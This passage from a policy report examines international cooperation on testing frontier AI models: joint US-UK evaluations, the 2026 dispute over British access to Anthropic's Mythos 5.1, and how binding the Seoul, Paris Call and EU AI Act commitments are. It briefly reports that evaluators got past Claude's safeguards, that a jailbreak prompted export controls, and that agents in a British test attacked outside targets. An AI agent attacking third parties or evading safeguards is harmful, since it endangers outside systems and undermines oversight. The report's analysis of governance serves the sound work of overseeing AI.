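1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Both scores are correct, but an official who didn't know about the attempts would think the two institutes had tested different models.

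The exercises required little political commitment from the governments. In the first two, the institutes used models whose weights anyone could download, so they needed no developer's consent and gave away no secrets. The aim was to improve the tests, and nobody had to decide what to do about a dangerous model.

### The American and British tests of 2024

Britain and the United States had made a more demanding commitment. In April 2024, according to the AI Security Institute, their two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange expert staff. Late that year they jointly tested two unreleased American models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

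Each institute ran its own tests before release, and the two then published a joint report on each model. They tested the models on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. The American testers got past those safeguards in most cases with methods that were already public. For hacking, the Americans used 40 public challenges, while the British used 47, some of them private, and reported results by level of difficulty. The table gives the British results at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

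| Model | American test | Best earlier model | British test | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

The two institutes disagreed both times about whether the new model was the best so far at hacking. Some of this is noise. Claude fell short on the American test by a single challenge, solving 13 of 40 (32.5%) when the best score was 14 (35%). But o1 was four challenges ahead on the American test and ten percentage points behind on the British one, probably because the challenges differed. If only one government had tested o1, its officials would have formed a more confident view than the evidence supported. That is a good argument for joint tests, and for publishing both sets of results instead of negotiating one verdict.

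These tests involved more cooperation than the Network's exercises, because the Americans let a foreign government examine American companies' unreleased products. The two institutes' later assessment of Kimi K3 didn't require either government to share access, because anyone can download that model.

### Sharing results and agreeing on responses

It is much harder to tell how far governments share results. According to the AI Security Institute, Britain signed another agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026, to collaborate on methods and share research findings. But such an agreement doesn't necessarily cover findings about an unreleased model, which a company may have supplied in confidence. Officials may well share those findings privately, but if they do, outsiders can't tell whether they are obliged to or decide case by case.

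Governments are not known to have agreed on how to respond to problems that arise in testing. When agents in a British test attacked outside targets in July 2026, AISI decided on its own to stop the runs and warn GitHub. The Network has published nothing on who should warn whom in such a case.

| Degree | Known examples | What a government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel testing | Most national tests, including Zero Energy | Nothing |
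| Shared methods | The Network's February list and July document; Inspect | Some freedom of method, if it follows them |
| Joint tests | The Network's three exercises; the American and British tests of 2024; Kimi K3 | Staff time and, for unreleased models, exclusive access |
| Shared results | Britain's agreements with the United States and Australia | Some control over its findings |
| Agreed responses | None known | Freedom to decide alone after a dangerous result |

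### The June suspension

Two disputes in 2026 tested whether the United States felt any obligation to share access with allies. The first was over the use of models. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials learned of a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. The ban also covered foreign employees of American AI companies, and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. The *Financial Times* later described the episode in a report that Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* summarises in Russian.

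Members of Britain's House of Lords discussed the suspension on 16 June. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's spokesperson replied that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both models before their release. But this early access did not protect other British users when Washington cut off their access.

The European Commission objected more openly, calling security a common problem and warning that the measures should not discriminate against partners. This was a claim about how allies ought to treat each other, so it was closer to a norm than a complaint about inconvenience would be. But the Commission was objecting to a ban on using the models, and it is unclear whether it would have claimed a similar right to test them.

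AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own tests by late July, so any interruption to its access had ended by then. British officials were still worried, and the *Financial Times* reported that in August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect the country.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The second dispute was about testing itself. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 only for approved American organisations, and AISI did not get access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had declined to submit the model. ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from its pre-release testing.

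AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who leads the Commons committee on business and trade. De Zoete's letter stated that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He didn't give the company's reason. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but the *Financial Times* could not confirm it. Anthropic declined to comment, though it had earlier announced that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

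On 24 September Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, those sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

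A senior American official defended the request to Politico by saying that these were American companies. The official called it "our policy with every new frontier model", a phrase Mint also quoted. That seems somewhat inconsistent with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Perhaps American agencies had finished testing Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release, or the official may have been describing a new policy as an existing one.

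It is also unclear whether the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1, because Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch and nobody has published the request or its date. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated as fact that the White House had caused Anthropic to withhold the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic could also have decided to keep the first release within the United States after its experience in June.

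On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and would let developers share models with AISI before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government had worked with Washington and the companies "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported.

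Narayan used the word "retain", although the press reported a reversal. Reuters noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, published by The Indian Express, that British ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Much of the story therefore rests on unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI | AISI's director, in a letter |
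| By 3 September | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release | AISI's director and the Cabinet Office |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Unnamed American and British sources |
| 11 October | The *Telegraph* reports the reversal | No American official by name |
| 12 October | AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, in a speech |
| 1 December | AISI publishes results for GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI |

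Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the restriction may have lasted longer. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days.

Reports also differ on what Washington wanted. Politico reported that American agencies would test each model before the British could have it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, described a policy that required White House approval. Testing first would only delay access, but the White House could refuse approval. It is also unclear what replaced the policy. American agencies may still test models first, with a promise to finish before the release date.

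### What Britain has received since

In October, Narayan named only one of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This example shows that AISI was getting new American models, but it is weak evidence of a reversal because the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had tested it by 1 December. AISI ran the model without the safeguards that normally block help with cyberattacks, which suggests OpenAI gave AISI special access. But the reports don't make clear whether the testing happened before the release. AISI also plans to run its Zero Energy test on other companies' models.

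Neither announcement named a new Anthropic model. Anthropic may still have supplied one, since AISI doesn't announce everything it tests. But Mythos 5.1 was the only model AISI had officially confirmed it didn't have, and the public still doesn't know whether AISI ever got it.

### Privilege or expectation

On one reading of the dispute, British access is a privilege that Washington can withdraw. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI, which relies on the companies' goodwill, can no longer take privileged access for granted. The American official who defended the request cited the companies' nationality and mentioned no duty to allies. Trump's June order on testing also supports this reading. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the order reinforces the state's claim to assess a model before anyone else does.

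The request also came from outside the testing network. NIST's centre had founded the Network and had agreed in 2024 to share access to models with Britain, but the Office of the National Cyber Director still asked companies to withhold them. The evaluators seem to have stayed on good terms. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's speech, called the American centre a partner. Officials in a network can come to share norms, as Slaughter described, but their governments may not feel bound by them.

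The other reading is that the dispute revealed an expectation that was forming. Britain had received unreleased American models for about two years. When one failed to arrive, British officials treated this as a serious break with normal practice, and ministers lobbied until Washington gave way. This fits Oran Young's account of how patterns of behaviour become obligations. Washington's concession also matters because Britain has no major frontier developer and so couldn't have retaliated by withholding models of its own.

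The reversal has other possible explanations, however. American agencies may have finished their reviews. The companies may have wanted AISI back because it finds flaws in their products that the American centre doesn't report. Trump may have done a favour for an ally that asked, and he could ask for something in return next time.

Britain's conduct counts somewhat against the second reading. If London believed it had a right to early access, it might have said so and cited the 2024 agreement. Instead, it spoke in its public statement of close cooperation and risks that cross borders. The sharper complaints came from anonymous officials. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country dependent on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident about the latest models. His answer sounds as if he saw the access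 as a concession that Britain had won and might lose. But diplomats often avoid accusing an ally in public, and any private protest could have been blunter.

The evidence so far fits better with access being a privilege. The strict test for an emerging regime requires at least one government to complain when another fails to meet an obligation. Britain clearly wanted its access back, but it didn't publicly claim that the United States was obliged to provide it.

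Several kinds of evidence could change that judgment. The most direct would be a published agreement setting out when Britain gets a model and how much notice Washington must give before holding one back. A parliamentary committee could also ask for the messages between the two governments, which would show whether Britain had invoked the 2024 agreement or offered something in exchange. If Canada or Japan objected the next time Washington kept a model from AISI, Britain would no longer be alone in expecting AISI to get access. They would have a practical reason to object, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries on 30 November (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

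Uninterrupted access would show much less, because we would expect it under either reading as long as the British and American governments get along. A new disagreement would be more informative, particularly over a model like Mythos 5.1 that a company releases only to selected Americans.

To see how much more, take someone who at first thinks the two readings equally likely. (The probabilities here are invented.) Suppose that Washington would reverse itself within weeks 70% of the time if it felt an obligation, and 40% of the time if it was only granting a favour. The reversal then raises the probability of an obligation from 50% to

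0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4) = 64%.

Suppose Washington withholds another model but gives Britain notice, explains why, and sets a date for handing it over. A government that felt an obligation might do that half the time, and one that felt none perhaps 10% of the time. The probability that Washington feels an obligation would rise to about 90%. If Washington instead withheld the model without notice, explanation, or a date, and Britain again only praised the relationship, that probability would fall well below where it started.

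## How far the commitments bind

Britain would have had stronger grounds to complain about Mythos 5.1 if a published text had promised it access to the model. Companies and governments have published many other promises about AI safety since 2023, and a few are now legally binding. These promises are hard to compare because they differ in both precision and enforceability, and one doesn't guarantee the other. A vague promise, for example, can be backed by large fines.

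*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik et al., 2000) separates obligation, precision and delegation, which people tend to lump together when they call a rule "binding".

- Obligation is the strength of the legal commitment. It is highest for an unconditional treaty duty and lowest where the parties expressly deny any intention to be legally bound.
- Precision is how clearly the text defines what the parties must do. At the low end, nobody could work out whether a party had complied.
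- Delegation is how much authority the parties give to a third party to interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes or write new ones. A court with binding powers is at the high end, and the parties bargaining among themselves are at the low end.

International commitments can vary independently in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give to outside bodies such as courts. The Cold War arms treaties between Washington and Moscow imposed binding and precise duties but gave no court the power to settle disputes. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments made fairly precise promises about security and human rights but did not make them legally binding.

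Abbott and colleagues designed the scale for agreements between states, but most of the promises about AI testing come from companies. Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope objected in 2001 that the scale rests on too narrow a view of law, because custom and legitimacy can make people feel bound even where no court has jurisdiction. Their objection is fair here, since an unwritten understanding between British and American officials might have more effect than a declaration their leaders signed for publicity. But outsiders can't examine such an understanding, so it makes sense to start with the published texts.

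The table scores each instrument's provisions on testing and reporting from 0 (absent) to 3 (about as strong as ordinary domestic law). The scores are judgments, and a reasonable person could change several of them by a point.

| Instrument | Who makes the promise | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Companies | 1 | 2 | 0 |
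| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Five companies, to the US government | 1 | Unknown | 1 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, to the US government | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states and ten companies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Companies that choose to sign | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nobody; the law imposes duties on companies | 3 | 1 | 3 |

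### Seoul and Washington

Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments at a summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The text describes the commitments as voluntary, so they score 1 for obligation. The companies said they would assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

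That last promise is limited because each company sets its own thresholds, so two rivals can both keep it while accepting very different dangers. The commitments score 2 for precision because every company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and anyone could check online whether it had. They score 0 for delegation because companies decide for themselves how to take account of outside evaluations and whether they have crossed a threshold.

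The CAISI agreements are harder to score because the public can't read them. In 2024, NIST described the first two as memoranda of understanding. A signed agreement with a federal agency is probably a little more binding than a public pledge, but the companies face no known penalty for leaving. Delegation gets a 1 because a government body runs the tests, though it can't order a company to act on the results.

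Under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, which made one part of the Accord easier to check. Hiring an auditor is a much smaller commitment than letting the auditor see everything and acting on what it finds, so the score for precision stays at 1.

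The Accord is unusual in delegating audits to third parties paid by the companies they audit. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. It is unclear how far his job includes policing the Accord. If it does, he could embarrass a company that broke its commitments, but the Accord gives him no power to fine it.

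A company might still take the Accord seriously because the president can hurt it in other ways, as with the June export controls on Anthropic's models. But that pressure depends on what the president wants at the time, whereas a legalized commitment is supposed to hold regardless.

### The text of the Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, after a meeting that about 50 people joined, mostly by video. France had not signed a September statement in which more than twenty countries called for global regulation of frontier AI. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that France may have wanted to lead a statement of its own.

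The French presidency promised concrete actions in its *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). The declaration, which the Dutch foreign ministry reproduced in full as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), is less concrete, and its firmness varies a good deal by subject.

Developers commit to support the testing of their models by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing today could therefore say that it was following its existing practice. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, accurately reported that the firms would permit "some" independent testing.

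The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This may be the most useful commitment, because an official comparing two models wouldn't have to guess whether the evaluators had counted successes the same way. But the text sets no date and doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive. The repository "could" include test protocols and results but isn't required to.

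The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning systems. For serious cyber incidents and loss of control over AI, they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline and names no office to contact. If it had existed in July, when agents in a British test attacked outside targets, AISI could not have learned from it whom to warn.

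The shutdown promise is firmer. Developers commit to build fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model's operations, including during training and internal use, and the commitment isn't qualified by "where appropriate." Covering internal use matters because a test just before release comes too late to catch problems that arise there. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. Developers also haven't committed to using these mechanisms in specific circumstances, so one could install effective mechanisms and still keep a dangerous model running.

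One sentence, which sounds much stricter than the rest, commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognized, with oversight by those authorities and credible third-party evaluation. European Union law already requires most of this. In the United States, no federal authority has set mandatory safety standards for frontier models, so American developers are promising to follow standards that don't exist yet, though the promise could become important if such standards are ever set.

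Governments promise less than companies. They commit to secure channels for whistleblowers and recognize a need to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. No government commits to test a particular model, warn another government within a set period, or accept another's findings. The general commitment to share information comes closest, but it is too vague for one signatory to accuse another of breaking it. The Paris Call therefore scores only 1 for precision, despite its reasonably clear sentence on shutdown. It scores 0 for delegation because it gives no third party authority over any dispute.

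According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency said that the declaration brought together, for the first time, company commitments to a coordinated international response. That seems to overstate its novelty, because companies had made commitments at an international summit in Seoul two years earlier, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them among its foundations. It is less common for heads of government and AI companies to sign the same text.

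### Who signed it

Published lists of signatories disagree, but the differences have a likely explanation.

| Account | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian government's list | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | 10 |
| Dutch government's list | 9: the same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | 9, without Sakana AI |
| French account of the meeting | France and 8 others took part | 7 took part |

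Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names the ten companies on the Canadian list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed. The figure of seven, according to ABC Color, refers to companies whose executives attended the meeting, and a company could sign without attending.

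The nine states on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight foreign countries whose leaders took part, so the Dutch ministry probably listed the participants as signatories. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* distinguishes signatories from participants and counts six signatories. But Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first governments to endorse the text, so some doubt remains. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A leader who had attended without signing might naturally say this, but it doesn't prove that she didn't sign. The Canadian government said it would keep updating its list, so later counts may be higher.

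The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. No official representative of the European Union took part, which is odd because the Union has the strongest powers over the companies that signed.

### Whether the Paris Call lacks teeth

The sharpest criticism came from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which said that the declaration lacked force. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign for an international agreement on unacceptable uses of AI, describes CeSIA as an independent Paris nonprofit that works to prevent major AI risks. Stanciuc adds that the signatories agreed on no shared limits to risk. CeSIA had made a similar complaint about a summit in India earlier in the year, in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras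 et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement's content, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". A further difficulty is that Canada's government now has money in one of the companies it would have to hold to the declaration. It had announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before the signing.

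On the text, the critics are right. The French communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, as Libnanews noted.

Macron's comments to *Les Echos* on the day of the meeting partly answer CeSIA, though he wasn't responding to it. He said that France would champion European regulation and push the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) quotes him, in French, as saying "We are creating the beginning of a regulation of frontier AI". On this view, enforceable rules would come later. He also described a separate charter on children, in which companies would accept the principle of auditing and certifying models before children use them. The presidency said that this charter was meant to inform lawmaking.

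### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that today's frontier models exceed. Since August 2025, the developers of these models have had to evaluate them (including by attacking their safeguards), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

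For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to go through four steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including the source code.
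3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk. It can also make the developer restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market.
4. It can impose a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million.

Because of these powers, the Act scores 3 for both obligation and delegation. It scores only 1 for precision, because the duty to evaluate refers to protocols that reflect "the state of the art", and people can argue indefinitely about what that means. The Act also doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Developers run the required tests themselves, and the Commission's own testers might not examine a model until after its release.

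The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. A developer doesn't have to sign it, but signing offers a recognized way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all, though the Act still applies to it. Under the safety chapter, a company sends the Commission's AI Office a risk report for each new model and brings in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. It also has deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. They run from the moment when the company learns that its model was involved:

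| Type of incident | Days to first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Other serious harm, for example to health | 15 |

This is the kind of rule that the Paris Call leaves out. A regulator can count to five.

Although the Commission has these powers, its publicly known work so far has been mostly preparation. It issued guidelines on which companies the rules cover, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing. It had also said it would help companies that signed the Code to comply during the first year. Requests for information can stay confidential, so outsiders may not know when the Commission takes its first step against a developer.

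It is too early to expect a fine, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its defence. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine, against X, in December 2025. At the same speed, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would come in late 2028. That would be fast for a regulator, but a developer might replace its leading model several times during the case. The Commission's power to restrict a model may therefore matter more than its power to fine, if it is willing to restrict an American company's model despite the US government's objections.

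For the 27 member states, this is a high degree of international delegation, because they gave a common body authority that none of them has alone. The Act places no obligations on the American or British governments, which could stop testing without breaking European law.

### American state laws

The American developers also face legal requirements at home, but these come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act also legally binds them to follow their own frameworks, which the commitments they made in Seoul did not.

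New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar rules on publication, but gives a company only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay that, so publicity and the risk of private lawsuits may do more to make it comply. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

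One weakness of the disclosure rules in California and New York is that a company writes its own description of what it does. Illinois has gone further with a law on audits. An auditor can check the company's description against its records. How much audits add depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see, and the arguments over METR's access to the AI companies suggest that companies will contest both.

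These laws apply to the same few developers wherever their offices are, as long as they do business in the state. A company is unlikely to write separate safety frameworks for California, New York and the EU, so it may follow the strictest rules everywhere. But the federal government could still block the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Foreign governments also can't rely on state laws for access, because a state can't promise it to another country on behalf of the United States.

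### Whether companies kept earlier promises

If companies mostly kept their voluntary promises, the lack of enforcement would matter less. The most careful study of their record is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing before release, information sharing and the security of model weights. The researchers turned each commitment into a detailed list of criteria and scored the companies on their public disclosures.

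OpenAI did best, with 83%. The average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, which matters for keeping dangerous models from thieves, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The other five must then have averaged about 54%.)

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its weights well but say nothing, because describing its defences could help an attacker. The 11 companies that scored zero may therefore have guarded their models, but nobody outside could tell. Commitments are almost useless as a basis for trust between governments if nobody can see whether they are kept.

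The Seoul commitments had mixed results too. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Siméon Campos and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI, which advocates stronger standards and later signed the Paris Call, so their criteria are likely to be demanding. Even so, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted, the companies mostly did the easy thing that anyone could check, which was to publish a framework, rather than the harder work of making it a good one.

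At least one company has been publicly accused of breaking its commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. In August, *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and that Google had given the model to the British institute only after release. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, which is what a score of 0 for delegation means in practice. The episode also bears on whether an international regime is forming, because the complaint came from legislators and was about a company. No government is known to have complained to another.

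In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the firmest of the voluntary promises, its long-standing pledge not to train or deploy a model until it had shown that its safety measures were sufficient. CeSIA, in *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, pointed out that most people missed this because they were watching the company's fight with the Pentagon. Anthropic has since made new promises, including the access it now gives METR, so its record didn't simply get worse. But these promises are policies that the company can replace whenever circumstances change, so other parties can't plan around them as they could around obligations.

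### Whether soft promises harden into law

Supporters of the Paris Call can accept all of this and still defend the Call as a first step. Abbott and Duncan Snidal made the general argument for soft agreements in 2000. Governments often can't agree on hard law because it is harder to negotiate, takes away more of their freedom, and commits them before they understand the problem. A soft agreement lets them learn first and tighten the terms later.

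Published safety frameworks are the one good example in AI of a voluntary practice becoming a legal requirement. A few companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and in Seoul more companies promised to write their own. The European Code then set out what the frameworks should contain, and California required large developers to publish and follow them. Each stage borrowed from the one before, and legislators could require frameworks partly because companies had shown they could write them.

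Other promises became more binding and then less so. In October 2023, a few months after the first White House commitments, President Biden used a Cold War law on defence production to order developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The summit commitments also weakened. Taipei Times (2025) observed that the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul had produced specific testing promises from companies, while the Paris summit of February 2025 called for vague goals. In the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, reproduced by Digital Watch, the governments in Paris merely noted the earlier voluntary commitments. The companies' safety frameworks were due at that summit, but according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participants had to present them at sessions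 they had hastily organized in hotels around the city.

Even enacted law can be loosened. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for systems in sensitive areas such as policing and justice from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products such as industrial machinery to August 2028. The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards. CeSIA, in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, replied that the Act let the Commission write temporary specifications itself, and warned that the delay would encourage similar requests. The postponement didn't change the powers over general-purpose models, but companies that dislike those powers can now cite it as a precedent.

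A more serious objection is that nonbinding commitments can delay binding ones. Legislators have limited time, and companies can tell them that the problem is already being handled. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) argued that governments sometimes use nonbinding agreements to undermine binding rules they dislike. The history of online privacy in the United States fits this concern. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission advised Congress to let the industry regulate itself. A year later it surveyed websites, found that only about a fifth at least partly followed all four basic privacy practices, and asked for a law. Congress passed no general privacy law in the next 25 years.

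Cars in Europe are a more ambiguous case. In 1998 European manufacturers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average for all new cars was about 186 in 1995 and still about 154 in 2008. The EU then passed a law requiring 130 by 2015, and the industry beat it, reaching about 120 in official tests. Emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year before the law and by nearly 5 a year after it. Fuel prices and the recession explain some of the difference, and the tests increasingly understated emissions on the road. The voluntary promise did give way to a binding limit, but this took a decade, which is longer than frontier AI has existed.

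Whether a nonbinding promise became binding seems to have depended more on having a legislature ready to replace it with law than on how warmly anyone endorsed it. The EU and California had such legislatures. There is no equivalent for agreements between governments, which may be why the duties that have become binding so far all fall on companies. The carmakers' promise also had a numerical target and a deadline, so its failure was clear in 2008, and the Commission had warned that it would propose a law in that case. The Paris Call has no such target or deadline, so its signatories could still say they are working on the public repository if it doesn't exist in 2028.

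## Which states and developers take part

Even a binding rule on testing would do little about a company or government that had never accepted it. Whether most major AI labs now cooperate with government evaluators, as people often say, depends on which labs count as major and what counts as cooperating.

### Counting developers and models

The table lists twelve companies that train general-purpose models at or near the frontier. "International commitment" means the Seoul commitments of 2024 or the Paris Call of 2026. The last column covers only each company's strongest models, because most of the companies have also published the weights of smaller or older ones.

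| Developer | Agreement with a government evaluator | International commitment | Strongest models open-weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | Seoul, Paris Call | No |
| Google (US) | Yes | Seoul | No |
| Meta (US) | None announced | Seoul | No |
| Microsoft (US) | Yes | Seoul, Paris Call | No |
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | Seoul, Paris Call | No |
| xAI (US) | Yes | Seoul | No |
| Alibaba (China) | None known | None known | No |
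| ByteDance (China) | None known | None known | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | None known | None known | Yes |
| Moonshot AI (China) | None known | None known | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | None known | Seoul | Yes |
| Mistral AI (France) | None known | Seoul, Paris Call | Mostly |

Five of the twelve companies have an agreement with a government evaluator, and all five have one with the American centre, CAISI. Eight of the twelve have made an international commitment, but only four signed the Paris Call, and none of those four is Chinese. Z.ai accepted the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu AI.

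Meta is the main American developer that has not agreed to government tests before release. Tom's Hardware reported in May that every major American developer had agreed to them, but Meta had not. Meta did sign the White House Accord. CNA reported that the Accord's signatories aim to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and to have a board committee review their compliance, by 31 January 2027. Neither step would let a government test Meta's models.

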